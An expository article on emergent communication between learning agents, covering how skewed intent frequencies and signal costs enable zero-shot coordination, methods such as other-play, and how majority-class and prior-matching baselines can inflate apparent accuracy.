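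Agents learned to produce sentences slightly faster when the distribution was skewed. When the experimenters hid each word from the receiver with 10% probability, accuracy fell under both distributions, but it fell less under the skewed one, by about 5 percentage points when agents were learning to interpret sentences and about 6 points when they were communicating. During learning, this benefit was limited to verbs, subjects and objects. The receiver could sometimes infer a missing noun from the verb, so the gain came from predictable combinations rather than more regular signals.

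Skew made little difference to word order. The training languages used two orders equally often. In the experiment that compared the distributions, each pair tended to settle on a single order whether or not noun frequencies were skewed. Zhang and colleagues didn't report word order separately for common and rare combinations, so common combinations could still have kept an unusual order for longer.

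## Can known frequencies let agents who never trained together understand each other?

The agents discussed so far only had to understand partners they trained with or learned from. Cross-play is a harder test that pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers call success on it zero-shot coordination. The two agents can't agree on a convention beforehand, so they understand each other only if they independently arrived at the same one. Known intent frequencies make this possible, but only if some signals also take more effort to send than others.

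### Why strangers misunderstand each other

Earlier, strangers with random conventions for five intents understood each other in one round out of five on average. More generally, with N intents and N signals, any signal the sender uses is equally likely to stand for each of the N intents in a stranger's convention. The receiver is therefore right with probability 1/N, for common and rare intents alike, and expected accuracy is

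Σ p(k) × 1/N = 1/N,

whatever the prior. On average, exactly one intent gets through, however many there are.

With 1,000 intents and a Zipf prior, agents that never trained together understand each other in only 0.1% of rounds, whereas a receiver that always guesses the most common intent is right in 13%.

However, skew makes cross-play scores depend more on luck. With the five-intent prior, two pairs that happen to use the same signal for the most common intent average 0.58 in cross-play, while two pairs that use different signals for it average 0.11. A score from only a few pairs can therefore be well above or below the expected 0.2.

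### How two rankings single out a convention

Now suppose the signals differ in cost, and each pair tries to communicate as cheaply as possible. The average cost per round is

Σ p(k) × (cost of the signal for intent k).

By the rearrangement inequality, this sum is smallest when the most common intent has the signal that takes the least effort, the second most common has the signal that takes the second least, and so on. The swapping argument for message length applies here too.

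With the five-intent prior and signal costs of 1 to 5, the best assignment of signals to intents has an expected cost of 2.19 per round, and the reverse assignment has 3.81. If no two intents are equally common and no two signals have the same cost, only one of the 120 possible assignments minimizes the expected cost. A receiver that knows both rankings can therefore interpret a stranger's signal without having seen it used. For example, the signal with the third-lowest cost must stand for the third most common intent.

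As with the walking robot, neither ranking is enough by itself: every order costs 3 under a uniform prior and nothing under cheap talk.

However, the incentive to get the order right is much weaker for rare intents. If each signal costs one unit more than the one before, swapping the signals for the intents of rank k and k + 1 raises the average cost by

p(k) − p(k + 1) = 1 / (k(k + 1)H_N), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

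The table compares this penalty with the accuracy a pair would lose with a stranger that uses the right order.

| Ranks swapped | Extra cost per round | Accuracy lost with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.219 | 0.657 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.073 | 0.365 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.036 | 0.255 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.022 | 0.197 |

A sender and receiver that train together make the same swap, so during training they incur only the extra cost. For the two rarest intents, the loss with a stranger is nine times that cost, if one unit of cost matters as much as one success. With ten intents, the extra cost of swapping the two rarest falls to 0.004. In the 2020 robot-arm experiments, the rarer intents kept changing places during training, while the most common one nearly always had the movement with the lowest cost.

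### Five intents and ten signals

Bullard and colleagues tried a simple version of this game in 2020, with five intents under a Zipf prior and ten signals that each carried a different penalty. They trained five pairs with the penalties and five without. Both groups scored 0.97 with their own partners. With partners they had not trained with, agents trained with only the skewed prior scored 0.15, and those also trained with the penalties scored 0.58.

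The second score, 0.58, is above the 0.44 that a receiver would get by always naming the most common intent, but the spread was wide (±0.22). In 2021, Bullard and colleagues tested ten pairs on a very similar task and got a cross-play score of only 0.42. The 0.58 is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training finds the shared convention.

In the 2021 experiment, the cross-play score rose to 0.96 when the researchers kept only the best-performing 10% of training runs, so most of the failures must have come from pairs that had settled on a convention with the wrong order. These pairs have trouble correcting themselves because a sender that switches to a signal that takes less effort to send is misunderstood until the receiver changes too. But designers can compare their own runs by reward, without testing them with agents trained elsewhere, so discarding the poor ones is a fair remedy.

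Discarding poor runs isn't enough when several signals have the same cost. A harder task had 17 signals. One had the lowest cost, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. A pair that trains together does best to give the most common intent the lowest-cost signal and the other four intents the four signals in the group with the next-lowest cost. It can assign those four signals in 24 ways, all with the same total cost.

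Agents that trained separately and each picked one of these 24 conventions agree on the most common intent and have a one in four chance of agreeing on each of the others. Their expected accuracy is 0.438 + 0.562/4, or about 0.58. Bullard and colleagues measured 0.57 for the best runs and 0.24 for all runs. Better training of the same kind could hardly improve on 0.57, because the pairs in the best runs had already found optimal conventions, but not the same one.

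### Other-play

A method called other-play deals with such ties by training agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine. Strangers who each choose one of those nine at random match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, the only one that differs from the rest.

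Ordinary training maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected reward when the two agents use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where a relabelling is any renaming of situations and actions that leaves the game itself unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling in every training episode, so an agent can't learn to rely on "the third lever from the left".

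Relabelling one agent at random resembles pairing two agents that trained separately, whose labels are independent. Relabelling both agents in the same way changes nothing, so randomly relabelling just one has the same effect on the average reward as relabelling each independently.

In the 17-signal task, the relabellings shuffle signals of equal cost. The receiver can learn only a signal's cost group, so each group can carry just one intent and the agents have to use all five cost levels. If those levels are 1 to 5, the average cost is 2.19, compared with 1.56 for the best convention between training partners. The agents accept a slightly worse result with training partners so that strangers can understand them, as do the players who choose the 0.9 lever. In Bullard and colleagues' experiment, other-play scored 0.93 with both training partners and strangers.

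Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on hints. The maximum score is 25, and the relabellings shuffle the five card colours. Agents that scored 23.97 with their own partners scored 2.52 with strangers, and other-play raised the score with strangers to 15.32. For a stronger version of the agents, which also learned to predict whether cards were playable, other-play raised the score with strangers from 17.65 to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent, compared with 9.15 with an agent trained in self-play. These results show that the method works beyond toy games, although they did not depend on skewed frequencies.

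Hu and colleagues also argue that if all designers use other-play, none can gain by switching to another learning rule. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), this argument has a gap because other-play can have several optimal solutions that don't work with each other. When this happens, the designers also need a shared rule for choosing among them.

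Agreement among designers about conventions matters more generally. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained for zero-shot coordination avoid specialised conventions and so fail to coordinate with partners that use them. Expecting common intents to have low-effort signals doesn't help a receiver if the sender has settled on a different convention.

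### Discovering which signals are interchangeable

Other-play requires the designer to know the relabellings beforehand, and finding all of them is computationally hard in general. Bullard and colleagues' 2021 algorithm, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, finds the ones it needs from the agents' own disagreements. It works as follows:

1. Start with only the trivial relabelling, which changes nothing. The first round of training is then ordinary self-play.
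2. Train several pairs separately, using other-play with the relabellings found so far.
3. For every two pairs, search for a relabelling that turns one pair's convention into the other's, and keep it if the match is close enough.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

The idea behind step 3 is that relabelling an optimal convention gives another optimal convention, which a separate training run is just as likely to find. Differences between successful runs therefore show which signals are interchangeable.

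In the 17-signal task, the first round should reveal that the four signals in the second-lowest-cost group are interchangeable. Once that group can carry only one intent, the other three intents have to move to the next group, where the same thing happens. After a few rounds, each intent has its own cost level. The agents learn about the costs only through the reward.

| Method | Cross-play, 10 signals, no ties | Cross-play, 17 signals, with ties |
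|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common intent | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Self-play, all runs | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best runs only | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play, with the relabellings supplied | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Quasi-Equivalence Discovery | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Bullard and colleagues then removed the skew, the costs or both from the 17-signal task and trained with the new algorithm each time.

| Cross-play score | Uniform prior | Zipf prior |
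|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly signals | 0.20 | 0.93 |

This is the clearest evidence that agents who never trained together need to rank both the intents and the signals. Without skewed frequencies, they can rank the signals by cost but can't rank the intents. When signals have no costs, the agents can rank only the intents, so the signals carry no information. The score of 0.27 is below 0.44 because it measures the probability the receiver assigns to the right intent, and this receiver spreads its guesses roughly as prior matching would.

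The experiment was small, with five intents and single-layer networks. It also had exactly as many cost levels as intents. With fewer levels, some intents would have to share one, which would limit accuracy in the same way as having too few signals. With ten Zipf intents and five cost levels, for instance, accuracy could be at most 0.78.

The algorithm also depends on good training runs. If a pair has settled on a poor convention, comparing it with a good one may produce a false relabelling. The next round of training will then treat signals as interchangeable when they aren't. Bullard and colleagues consider this a serious risk, since even a slightly suboptimal convention can make communication with strangers fail completely.

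More recent work has extended the approach to other games. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn relabellings without knowing in advance how the game works or what its symmetries are. It reports that separately trained agents coordinate better with these relabellings than with the game's exact symmetries.

### Do strangers have the same rankings?

All of this requires both agents to rank the intents in the same order. In Bullard and colleagues' experiments, the prior was given and no two intents were equally likely. Agents that had to learn the prior from experience would agree on the order of common intents sooner than on the order of rare ones. With the five-intent prior, an agent that counts how often each intent comes up needs about 70 observations for a 99% chance of ranking the top two correctly, and about 2,200 for the bottom two.

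After 100 observations each, two agents would rank the two rarest intents differently about 43% of the time. If each agent follows its own ranking, such a disagreement lowers accuracy by 0.197. More experience would solve this problem if both agents met the same mix of intents, but not if they came from communities with different needs. Twomey and colleagues' estimates for colour suggest that communities' needs can differ greatly.

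Agents can't use frequency to tell apart intents that are exactly equally common. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) argues that when several things the agents could refer to are still symmetric, avoiding arbitrary conventions doesn't tell them which one to coordinate on. It proposes shared attention as an additional cue. In a signalling game, such a cue might let agents who never trained together distinguish two equally common intents.

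The agents must also agree on how much effort each signal takes. A movement that is easy for a robot on wheels may be hard for one on legs. If two agents ranked five signals in opposite orders, they would communicate only the middle intent correctly, and their accuracy would be 0.146, below the 0.2 expected from random conventions.

For this reason, Bullard and colleagues distinguish penalties that the environment imposes on every agent from penalties that a designer adds to training. Agents that never trained together can rely on the energy a movement requires, but they can rely on a length penalty only if every designer has added one. A length penalty would also leave many ties, since messages of the same length receive the same penalty.

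*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have different information about the payoffs. In one task, two agents each choose one of three levers and lose 2 points if their choices differ. The levers' rewards vary from game to game, and each agent sees them with its own random errors. Self-play agents generally did poorly with unfamiliar partners. Agents that had trained with noisy rewards did better, as long as their partner's errors were about as large as their own.

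When one agent had much more accurate information than the other, most of these pairs performed as if both had the worse information. The exception was agents that had trained with partners of varying accuracy and played 16 rounds together, seeing each other's choices. They learned to use the better-informed agent's knowledge. This training made little difference in a single round, because the agents had no way to share what they knew. It also helped little when only one partner had received it.

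Anwar and colleagues' games have no signals or intents, so they are only indirect evidence about conventions. But the games suggest that strangers with slightly different rankings could correct their mistakes over repeated rounds, whereas in a single round those strangers can use only what they already share.

### Focal points and Horn's rule

People often coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two people should go if they lose each other in New York and can't get in touch. Each looks for a place the other is also likely to think of, which Schelling called a focal point. Hu and colleagues note that focal points usually depend on names and associations that both people know. In their setting, agents share no labels for signals or situations, so they must rely on the structure of the game. Bullard and colleagues conclude that focal points don't apply to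 their agents.

That is true of focal points that depend on labels, but payoffs can also make one solution stand out, as with the 0.9 lever. Using the signal that takes the least effort for the most common intent could be a focal point based on payoffs.

Linguists have a similar idea called Horn's rule, after Laurence Horn. It holds that ordinary expressions get ordinary interpretations and unusual expressions get unusual ones. "Kill" suggests a typical killing, whereas "cause to die" suggests that the method was odd.

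An example in van Rooy's *Signalling games select Horn strategies* shows how frequency and cost could lead to this rule. One meaning has probability 0.8 and the other 0.2. A short expression could stand for either, and each meaning also has a longer expression of its own. Success is worth 1 with the short expression and 0.5 with a longer one.

| Use of the short expression | Average payoff |
|---|---|
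| For the common meaning (Horn's rule) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 |
| For the rare meaning | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 |

If the two meanings were equally likely, both conventions would pay 0.75, and there would be no reason to prefer either.

But both conventions are equilibria. If the listener takes the short expression to have the rare meaning, the speaker has to use it that way to be understood. The game theorist Prashant Parikh proposed that people choose the equilibrium with the highest average payoff. Van Rooy objects that this isn't a standard principle of game theory. Economists usually justify it by letting the players talk before the game, which would be circular in a game meant to explain how talking becomes possible. Van Rooy instead explains Horn's rule as a convention that evolved.

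The same objection applies to the rearrangement argument. It identifies the convention that takes the least effort on average but doesn't show that agents who never trained together would choose it. Other-play fills this gap by assuming that the designers have agreed on a learning rule.

In *Economic Laboratory Experiment on Horn's rule*, De Jaegher, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2008) tested whether people choose the efficient convention. Their 114 participants played a game in which one intent had a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25. The sender could send a message or stay silent. When a message cost 2 points, sending one only for the rare intent cost an average of 0.5 points per round, compared with 1.5 for sending one only for the common intent.

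To separate the explanations, they also changed the payoffs so that an uninformed receiver did best to act on the rare intent. The evolutionary explanation then predicts the opposite of Horn's rule, because silence already leads the receiver to act on the rare intent, so a message should come to mean the common one. The focal-point explanation still predicts Horn's rule, because following the rule still costs less.

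With costly messages, a large majority followed Horn's rule in both versions. With free messages, Horn's rule was still the most common choice overall, but it was less dominant, and earlier practice in guessing without messages had more influence. Some groups that had mostly used the opposite convention with free messages switched to Horn's rule when messages became costly. De Jaegher and colleagues conclude that efficiency acted as a focal point and that experience had a weaker effect.

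This supports the idea that people can use frequencies and costs to coordinate, but it isn't a strict test with strangers, because pairs stayed together for 20 rounds and saw the result of each one. Senders' strategies changed little, which suggests that many had the convention in mind from the start. Receivers took longer to learn it. The signalling system was also very small, since senders could only speak or stay silent, and participants may already have been used to mentioning only what is unusual.

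### Language models and people

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that language models often coordinate badly with strangers, even though they seem well placed to do so because they can read the rules of a game and reason about what a partner will do. In one of their games, the sender sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or off without losing points. The receiver earns 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for a mistake. The sender can also give up 5 points to show the receiver the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

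"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so a sender with an unknown partner should accept the penalty for showing the animal. Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog, and each justified its choice as the natural or usual one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option of showing the animal. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose this option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

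The models did worse when told that their partner was a copy of themselves. GPT-5.2 chose the safe option about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

Labels can also lead models away from the higher payoff. In another game, the models could coordinate either on a lever that paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. So even if frequencies and costs singled out one convention, language models might follow the meanings of words instead.

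One remedy was to give all the models a short set of written principles, which told them to avoid any convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. The models then consistently chose to show the animal. The principles would still allow a convention that gives common intents the low-effort signals, because reversing it would take more effort overall. However, the principles made the models too cautious in games where the partners could have developed a convention as they played.

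*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) studied partners who had time to adapt to each other. Two players took turns describing ten abstract figures so the other could pick out the right one. They played 50 rounds, and each figure came up once in every block of ten rounds. The LLM was GPT-5.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block |
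|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

People formed conventions with people, and models with models, but mixed pairs made much less progress. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 described shapes and their positions. With a human partner, GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse a description the partner had understood than one that had failed, although it did favour successful descriptions when paired with a copy of itself.

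Style was only part of the problem. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies and to shorten them over time. Descriptions in its games with people were then about as short as in games between two people, and accuracy improved a little. But pairs of a person and GPT-5 were still less accurate than pairs of people and reused fewer of each other's words. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures in similar ways before they can build a convention.

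The success of the GPT-5 pairs is weak evidence of how well agents would understand unfamiliar partners, because the two players were copies of one model. Their success may also depend on the set-up. Jones and colleagues cite a similar 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which the same player gave the descriptions throughout, and neither mixed pairs nor pairs of models formed conventions.

Every figure came up equally often in Jones and colleagues' game, so players couldn't use frequency to decide which figure should get the shortest name. Making some figures much more common would show whether people and models can use a shared frequency ranking to overcome their different ways of describing things. The game would also need to penalize both players for long descriptions, because GPT-5 had no other reason to be brief.

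## When does a good score reflect only guessing the commonest intent?

Under a skewed prior, a receiver that ignores every signal can be right often enough to seem to understand some of them. How often it is right depends on the prior and on how the experimenter calculates the score and chooses the distractors. In the 2020 robot-arm experiments by Bullard and colleagues, some scores are almost exactly what a receiver would get by always naming the most common intent. Others are clearly higher but may still reflect an understanding of only two or three intents.

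### Robot arms that signal by moving

Each sender received an intent, such as "yes", "turn left" or "come here", and moved a simulated four-joint robot arm for five time steps to communicate it. Its partner then had to name the intent. The intents followed a Zipf prior, and training penalized wrong answers and energy use, which depended on how sharply the joints changed speed. The ten agents in each population learned to communicate almost perfectly with their training partners.

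Bullard and colleagues then stopped training the senders and brought in a new receiver, the outside observer. It learned to name intents by watching eight of the ten senders and was then tested on whether it could understand the other two. This is easier than the cross-play described earlier, because the observer can learn from examples what different senders share. It can also learn which intent is most common.

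Depending on the condition, the observer saw either the whole movement or only the energy used, a single number. The senders' original partners had also seen one or the other. The table gives the observer's accuracy for each combination.

| Number of intents | Always naming the most common | Observer sees movements, partners saw movements | Observer sees movements, partners saw energy | Observer sees energy, partners saw movements | Observer sees energy, partners saw energy |
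|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The fourth column matches the second in every row, so the observer was probably just naming the most common intent. This may be because a sender whose partner sees only energy has to get the amount of energy right but can move the arm in any direction. An observer watching whole movements may then find no pattern that holds across senders.

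With five and ten intents, the observer did worse than guessing when the partners had seen whole movements. It had probably learned quirks of the eight senders that misled it about the other two. The only score for whole movements that beats guessing is 0.75, with two intents. It is weak evidence because the test used only two senders and another version of the paper gives 0.58 for the same condition.

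The scores for energy alone are much better. With two intents, the observer was nearly always right (up to 0.999 in a variant with extra training), because the two intents used clearly different amounts of energy. With five intents, it scored 0.76, which is higher than guessing could produce. The observer and unfamiliar senders therefore communicated to some extent, but only after the experimenters had told the observer which feature of the movement to use. Bullard and colleagues conclude that getting agents to share a structure and getting a stranger to discover it are separate problems.

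### Rare intents keep changing places

The observer can rely on energy only if different senders rank the intents in the same order. Training usually left the most common intent on the lowest-energy movement but kept reassigning the rarer ones, because mixing those up barely lowers performance. Bullard and colleagues saw more of this reassignment when partners saw whole movements, which can vary in many more ways than a single number.

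To reduce the reshuffling, Bullard and colleagues tried pretraining the senders to minimise energy equally for every intent, so that all intents would start at similar levels. It isn't clear whether this helped, because the two versions of the paper give different results for ten intents when the partners had seen whole movements and the observer saw energy.

| Version | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
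|---|---|---|
| Bullard and colleagues, with the 0.61 result | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Bullard and colleagues, other version | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Senders without pretraining get the best score for ten intents in one version but do worse than guessing in the other, where the introduction attributes the best result to pretraining. The 0.61 figure is therefore fragile and doesn't show that pretraining works.

### How many intents does a score of 0.61 represent?

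An accuracy of 0.61 doesn't mean that the observer understood most of the ten intents. An observer that recognises only the few most common intents has an accuracy equal to their total probability, which also limits the accuracy of agents with too few signals.

| Number of intents | Recognising only the most common | Only the top two | Only the top three | Best score from energy, without pretraining |
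|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | – | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

With ten intents, the observer scored slightly worse than a receiver that always recognises the three most common intents and no others. With five intents, it scored between a receiver that recognises only the top two and one that recognises only the top three. Going from five intents to ten may therefore not have increased the number it understood.

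The observer would also get the same score if it always recognised the most common intent and got each of the others right 41% of the time. Its uniform accuracy would then be 0.47, compared with 0.30 if it recognised only the top three. A frequency-weighted accuracy of 0.61 is compatible with a uniform accuracy anywhere between 0.29 and 0.87. The reshuffling of the rare intents makes the lower part of this range more likely, but the overall score isn't enough to determine the uniform accuracy.

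A score below the majority-class level is also ambiguous, because a receiver can get a good deal of information from the signals and still score that low. For example, a receiver that always recognised the three rarest of five intents but no others would score 0.34, less than one that always named the most common intent.

Something like this may have happened in a 2020 version of the 17-signal game. Bullard and colleagues report that agents trained with only a skewed prior scored 0.20 with unfamiliar partners, which is what unrelated conventions would give. Agents that were also penalized for their signals scored 0.35. A receiver would still have done better by ignoring its partner and always guessing the most common intent, which scores 0.44. The increase to 0.35 suggests that the conventions had something in common, but scores varied too much between pairs (±0.2) for strong conclusions.

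Comparing a skewed prior with a uniform one raises a similar problem. In cross-play with ten intents and no outside observer, none of the robot arms' conventions worked well with unfamiliar partners. Bullard and colleagues still saw some value in a skewed prior, since it lets agents agree in advance on which intents matter most. However, always guessing the most common intent scores 0.10 under a uniform prior and 0.34 under a Zipf prior, so scores could rise by that much without any agreement about signals.

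### Why the same blind receiver can score 0.44 or 0.28

The majority-class strategy gives the highest accuracy a receiver can reach without the signal in a reconstruction game. But a network trained without a usable signal often learns prior matching instead, because researchers usually train networks on log loss. Suppose the receiver assigns probability q(k) to intent k. Its average log loss is

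−Σ p(k) log q(k).

If a receiver has no information about the intent and always outputs the distribution q, its expected log loss is −Σ p(k) log q(k), where p is the prior. This loss exceeds the entropy of the prior by Σ p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)), which is never negative and is zero only when q(k) = p(k) for every intent k. The receiver therefore does best by outputting the prior.

A receiver that outputs the five-intent prior has a loss of 2.06 bits. One that puts 96% on the most common intent and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 3.76 bits, because log loss is high whenever one of the other intents comes up, which happens in 56% of rounds.

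If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the receiver tries to maximise Σ p(k)q(k), where p(k) is the frequency of intent k and q(k) is the probability that the receiver guesses it. This sum is largest when the receiver always guesses the most common intent, so it learns to do that.

A receiver that outputs the prior can get two different scores. If the experimenter counts its most probable answer, it always names the most common intent and scores 0.44. If the score is the probability it assigned to the right intent, its average equals the accuracy of prior matching:

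Σ p(k) × p(k) = Σ p(k)² = 0.28.

The baseline classifier in the machine learning library scikit-learn, *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, works this way by default. It returns the most frequent class as its prediction and the class frequencies as its probabilities.

| Number of intents | Guessing uniformly | Prior matching, Zipf prior | Majority-class strategy, Zipf prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
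| 5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

In the 2021 test with a skewed prior and free signals, Bullard and colleagues trained the agents on log loss, and the agents scored 0.27. The receivers therefore probably learned to output the prior, which would score 0.28. With a uniform prior, the same strategy would score 0.20, which matches the result for that case.

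The spread of scores between pairs also suggests that the receivers were outputting the prior. It was only about 0.0001, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary self-play on the same task. Receivers that all output the prior would get the same score, whereas pairs with conflicting conventions would get very different scores depending on which intents matched. The remaining difference of 0.01 might come from incomplete training or from a small bonus for varied choices, which could each make the receiver's guesses slightly too even.

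Bullard and colleagues describe naming the most likely intent as optimal in this condition, and attribute the lower score to agents spreading probability over several signals for the same intent. That can't fully explain the lower score, because a receiver that always names the most common intent scores 0.44 however the sender spreads its choices. The receiver must also be spreading its guesses over several intents, and the paper does elsewhere describe it as predicting intents according to how likely they are.

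The choice between these two baselines can reverse a conclusion. *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates* (Schlottmann, 1989) gives a made-up example from psychology, where prior matching is called the proportional chance criterion and the majority-class strategy is called the maximum chance criterion. A test sorts 314 people into three groups: 30 with an organic brain syndrome, 75 psychiatric cases and 209 who are neither. The test is right 63.7% of the time, significantly better than the 50.9% expected from prior matching, but assigning everyone to the largest group would be right 66.6% of the time.

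Schlottmann recommends the maximum chance criterion when groups differ greatly in size, as they do under a Zipf prior. The test still has some value because it correctly identifies 20 of the 30 people with a brain syndrome, all of whom would be missed by always guessing the majority class.

### Guessing between two candidates

In a discrimination game with one distractor, it is tempting to take 50% as the score for guessing. This can be far too low. Suppose the target comes from the five-intent Zipf prior and the distractor is equally likely to be any of the other four intents. A receiver that has learned the prior can ignore the signal and pick the more common candidate. It is right whenever the distractor is rarer than the target:

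accuracy = Σ p(k) × (N − k)/(N − 1).

The distractor is always rarer than the target when the target is the most common intent, three times in four when the target is the second most common, and so on. Weighting these chances by how often each intent is the target gives 0.438 + 0.164 + 0.073 + 0.027 + 0, so the distractor is rarer 70% of the time.

| Number of intents | Reconstruction game, naming the most common intent | Discrimination game, picking the more common candidate |
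|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 44% | 70% |
| 10 | 34% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 87% |

Adding intents makes guessing harder in a reconstruction game but easier in this discrimination game. With 1,000 intents, a uniformly chosen distractor is usually rare, while the target is often common, so picking the more common of the two is usually right. An experimenter could see 85% accuracy, compare it with the 50% expected from random choice, and conclude that the agents communicate well when they are ignoring the signals.

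Changing how the distractor is chosen largely removes the problem. If the distractor comes from the other four intents in proportion to their probabilities, blind accuracy falls to 58%. The remaining advantage over 50% arises because the distractor can't be the same as the target, which makes the most common intent slightly more likely to be the target than the distractor. If the target and the distractor both come independently from the same prior, the more common of the two is equally likely to be either one, so blind accuracy is exactly 50%.

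Dessí, Crepaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Focus on What's Informative and Ignore What's not*, sampled pairs of objects at random. Each object had five features with four possible values each. In one condition, all values were equally likely. In another, one feature had the same value 75% of the time. Agents scored about 98.5% in both conditions, compared with 50% for guessing, so the high score under skew reflects communication.

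The skew changed what the agents communicated. Their messages carried only 0.07 bits about the skewed feature, compared with 0.62 bits when its values were equally likely, and more about each of the other four features. This makes sense because a feature can't help the receiver choose between two objects that share its value, and two random objects share the skewed feature's value 59% of the time, compared with 25% for a feature whose values are equally likely.

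Experimenters can also create a skew unintentionally. Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, studied systems that use an English description to identify an object in a photograph. They trained and tested one without the descriptions.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Photograph only | 41% |
| Photograph and description | 71% |

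Comparing the full system with random choice overstates how much it gained from the descriptions, because it scored 50 percentage points above random choice but only 29 above the system that never saw them. Cirik and colleagues trace this to how the dataset was built. Its makers included an object only if the photograph contained several of the same type, so many types were hardly ever targets. Of 90 types, 43 were the target less than 1% of the times they appeared, and the system could rule these out without reading the descriptions.

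A test of unfamiliar objects can contain a similar clue. Rodríguez Luna and colleagues removed red triangles, blue squares and green circles from training, then tested agents on rounds where the target was always one of these. The three distractors came from both familiar and unfamiliar objects. They gave the chance level as 25%, and agents trained on skewed object frequencies with the least-effort penalty scored 52%.

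If a third of the distractors were also unfamiliar, a receiver could score about 60% by always picking an unfamiliar object, choosing at random if there were several. Nothing in training would have taught the agents to do this, so they weren't necessarily guessing. But a receiver can, without the signal, score higher than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

### When guessing is the sensible policy

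A receiver does better by always naming the most common intent when it is paired with a stranger under cheap talk and has no reason to expect a shared convention.

Often a receiver will think that a stranger might share its convention. Let t be the probability that the stranger does, and suppose that otherwise the stranger uses a random one-to-one convention. The receiver gets the signal that, in its own convention, stands for the intent of rank k. Under a Zipf prior, it should trust the signal rather than name the most common intent when

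t > (k − 1)/(N + k − 1).

The threshold is higher for rarer intents. Without a shared convention, the signal could mean any intent, and the most common one is a much better guess than a rare one.

| Intent the signal would stand for, out of five | Probability of a shared convention needed to trust it |
|---|---|
| Most common | 0 |
| Second | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.29 |
| Fourth | 0.38 |
| Rarest | 0.44 |

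A receiver that assigns a 25% chance to a shared convention should trust only the signals for the two most common intents and otherwise name the most common one. Its expected accuracy is then 0.46, compared with 0.44 for ignoring every signal and 0.40 for trusting every signal. So a receiver may fail to name rare intents because it is uncertain that the convention is shared, even if it has a signal for each.

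This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the rare intent is a warning about a predator, a receiver may do better to act on the warning even when it has probably misunderstood the signal.

It also assumes a single round. Over many rounds, guessing can keep a pair stuck in pooling even though both agents would be better off with a convention.

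## Which baselines and measures separate coordination from guessing?

An experimenter can separate coordination from guessing in five steps:

1. Calculate the best score a receiver could reach without the signal in the game and test actually used.
2. Train a receiver without signals, and use its score as the baseline if it beats the calculated one.
3. Test rare intents often enough to measure how well the agents convey them.
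4. Report accuracy both weighted by frequency and with every intent counted equally, along with the gain over the blind baseline.
5. Give the receiver signals from other rounds and check whether its answers get worse.

### Calculating the blind baseline

The baseline depends on how often each intent comes up in the test, which may differ from training, and on how the receiver answers. In a reconstruction game,

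blind accuracy = Σ w(k) × q(k),

where w(k) is the share of test rounds with intent k and q(k) is how often the receiver names that intent. The table applies this to ten intents that followed a Zipf distribution in training.

| How the test draws intents | Receiver gives its top choice | Receiver samples from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the Zipf prior | 0.34 | 0.18 |
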